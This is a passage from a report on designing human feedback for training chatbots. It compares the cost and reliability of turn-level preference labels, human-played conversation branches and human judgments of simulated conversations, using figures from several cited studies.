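Human judgment is an imperfect standard. Evaluators in Shi and colleagues' study agreed with each other on only 63% of the pairs they compared, even with a checklist of the user's own preferences. Someone who rates after the outcome may also blame a sound reply for a bad result that was due to luck. Luck plays no part in the store example, because the TV either has 8K or it does not. In counseling, a client may have a bad week for reasons unrelated to the counselor, and one person's rating after one outcome is as noisy as a single rollout.

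### The cost of having people play out each branch

Turn choices are quick and inexpensive to collect. In the 2022 comparison, each one took a worker about 90 seconds on average, including writing a message to the chatbot and a reason for the choice. *DxHF* (2025), a study of a tool that helps annotators compare long replies, paid participants £6 for a session of about half an hour. Each comparison took three to six minutes, depending on whether the session covered ten or five.

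Playing out a branch takes longer than judging a turn, and each label needs at least two sessions, one per branch. In Liang and colleagues' study, sessions paid $1.10 and had a median length of just under five minutes. If two branches differed as much as the study's two chatbots did, nine people per branch would rank the better one first about 95% of the time. One label would then take 18 sessions, costing $19.80 and using about an hour and a half of people's time. If the outcome were pass or fail, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the same reliability would take 266 sessions and cost $293. At the same hourly pay, a 90-second choice between turns costs about 34 cents.

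Using one person per branch is the better use of money for training because, as noted earlier, many noisy labels can be worth more than a few reliable ones. Labels for 10,000 pairs would cost $22,000 and, if the gaps were as large as in the store, would be right about 71% of the time. Turn choices for the same pairs would cost about $3,400.

Using people rather than simulated users also rules out one way of reducing the number of rollouts needed. A developer can send the same simulated user down both branches, which cancels some of the random variation, but a person who has been through one branch knows too much to go through the other. Liang and colleagues barred participants from taking part twice, partly because a bad experience could bias how they saw chatbots afterwards. Each branch therefore needs its own people, and differences between them add noise.

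Outcome labels take even more of people's time when tasks are longer. The writing sessions in Wu and colleagues' user study lasted at least eight exchanges, while Zhang, Knox and Choi's proposal for human double-turn labels would need only one reply from each annotator. Some outcomes take weeks to appear. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that one-shot ratings can mislead when the consequences come later or when the user has to follow the advice to learn what matters. A developer can't ethically give a smoker the worse of two counseling replies just to observe the outcome, and Liang and colleagues cite the difficulty of exposing people to real consequences as a reason to use simulation.

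People can instead judge finished conversations from simulated branches, which takes less of their time. In the 2022 comparison, choosing between two whole conversations took a little over a minute. Readers reached similar verdicts whether the chatbot had talked to a person or to a copy of itself. Its win rates against the three rivals were 77%, 56% and 70% in conversations with people, and 82%, 55% and 66% in conversations with itself. The resulting labels reflect human judgment of tone and values, but also any unrealistic behavior by the simulated user.

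People could also play out a small random sample of branches to check the cheaper labels. With one person per branch, 1,000 pairs would cost $2,200 at Liang and colleagues' rates. If these labels were right 71% of the time, the earlier correction for noisy labels would estimate the accuracy of a model judge or simulator with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Human and model errors are also more likely to be independent, as the correction requires.
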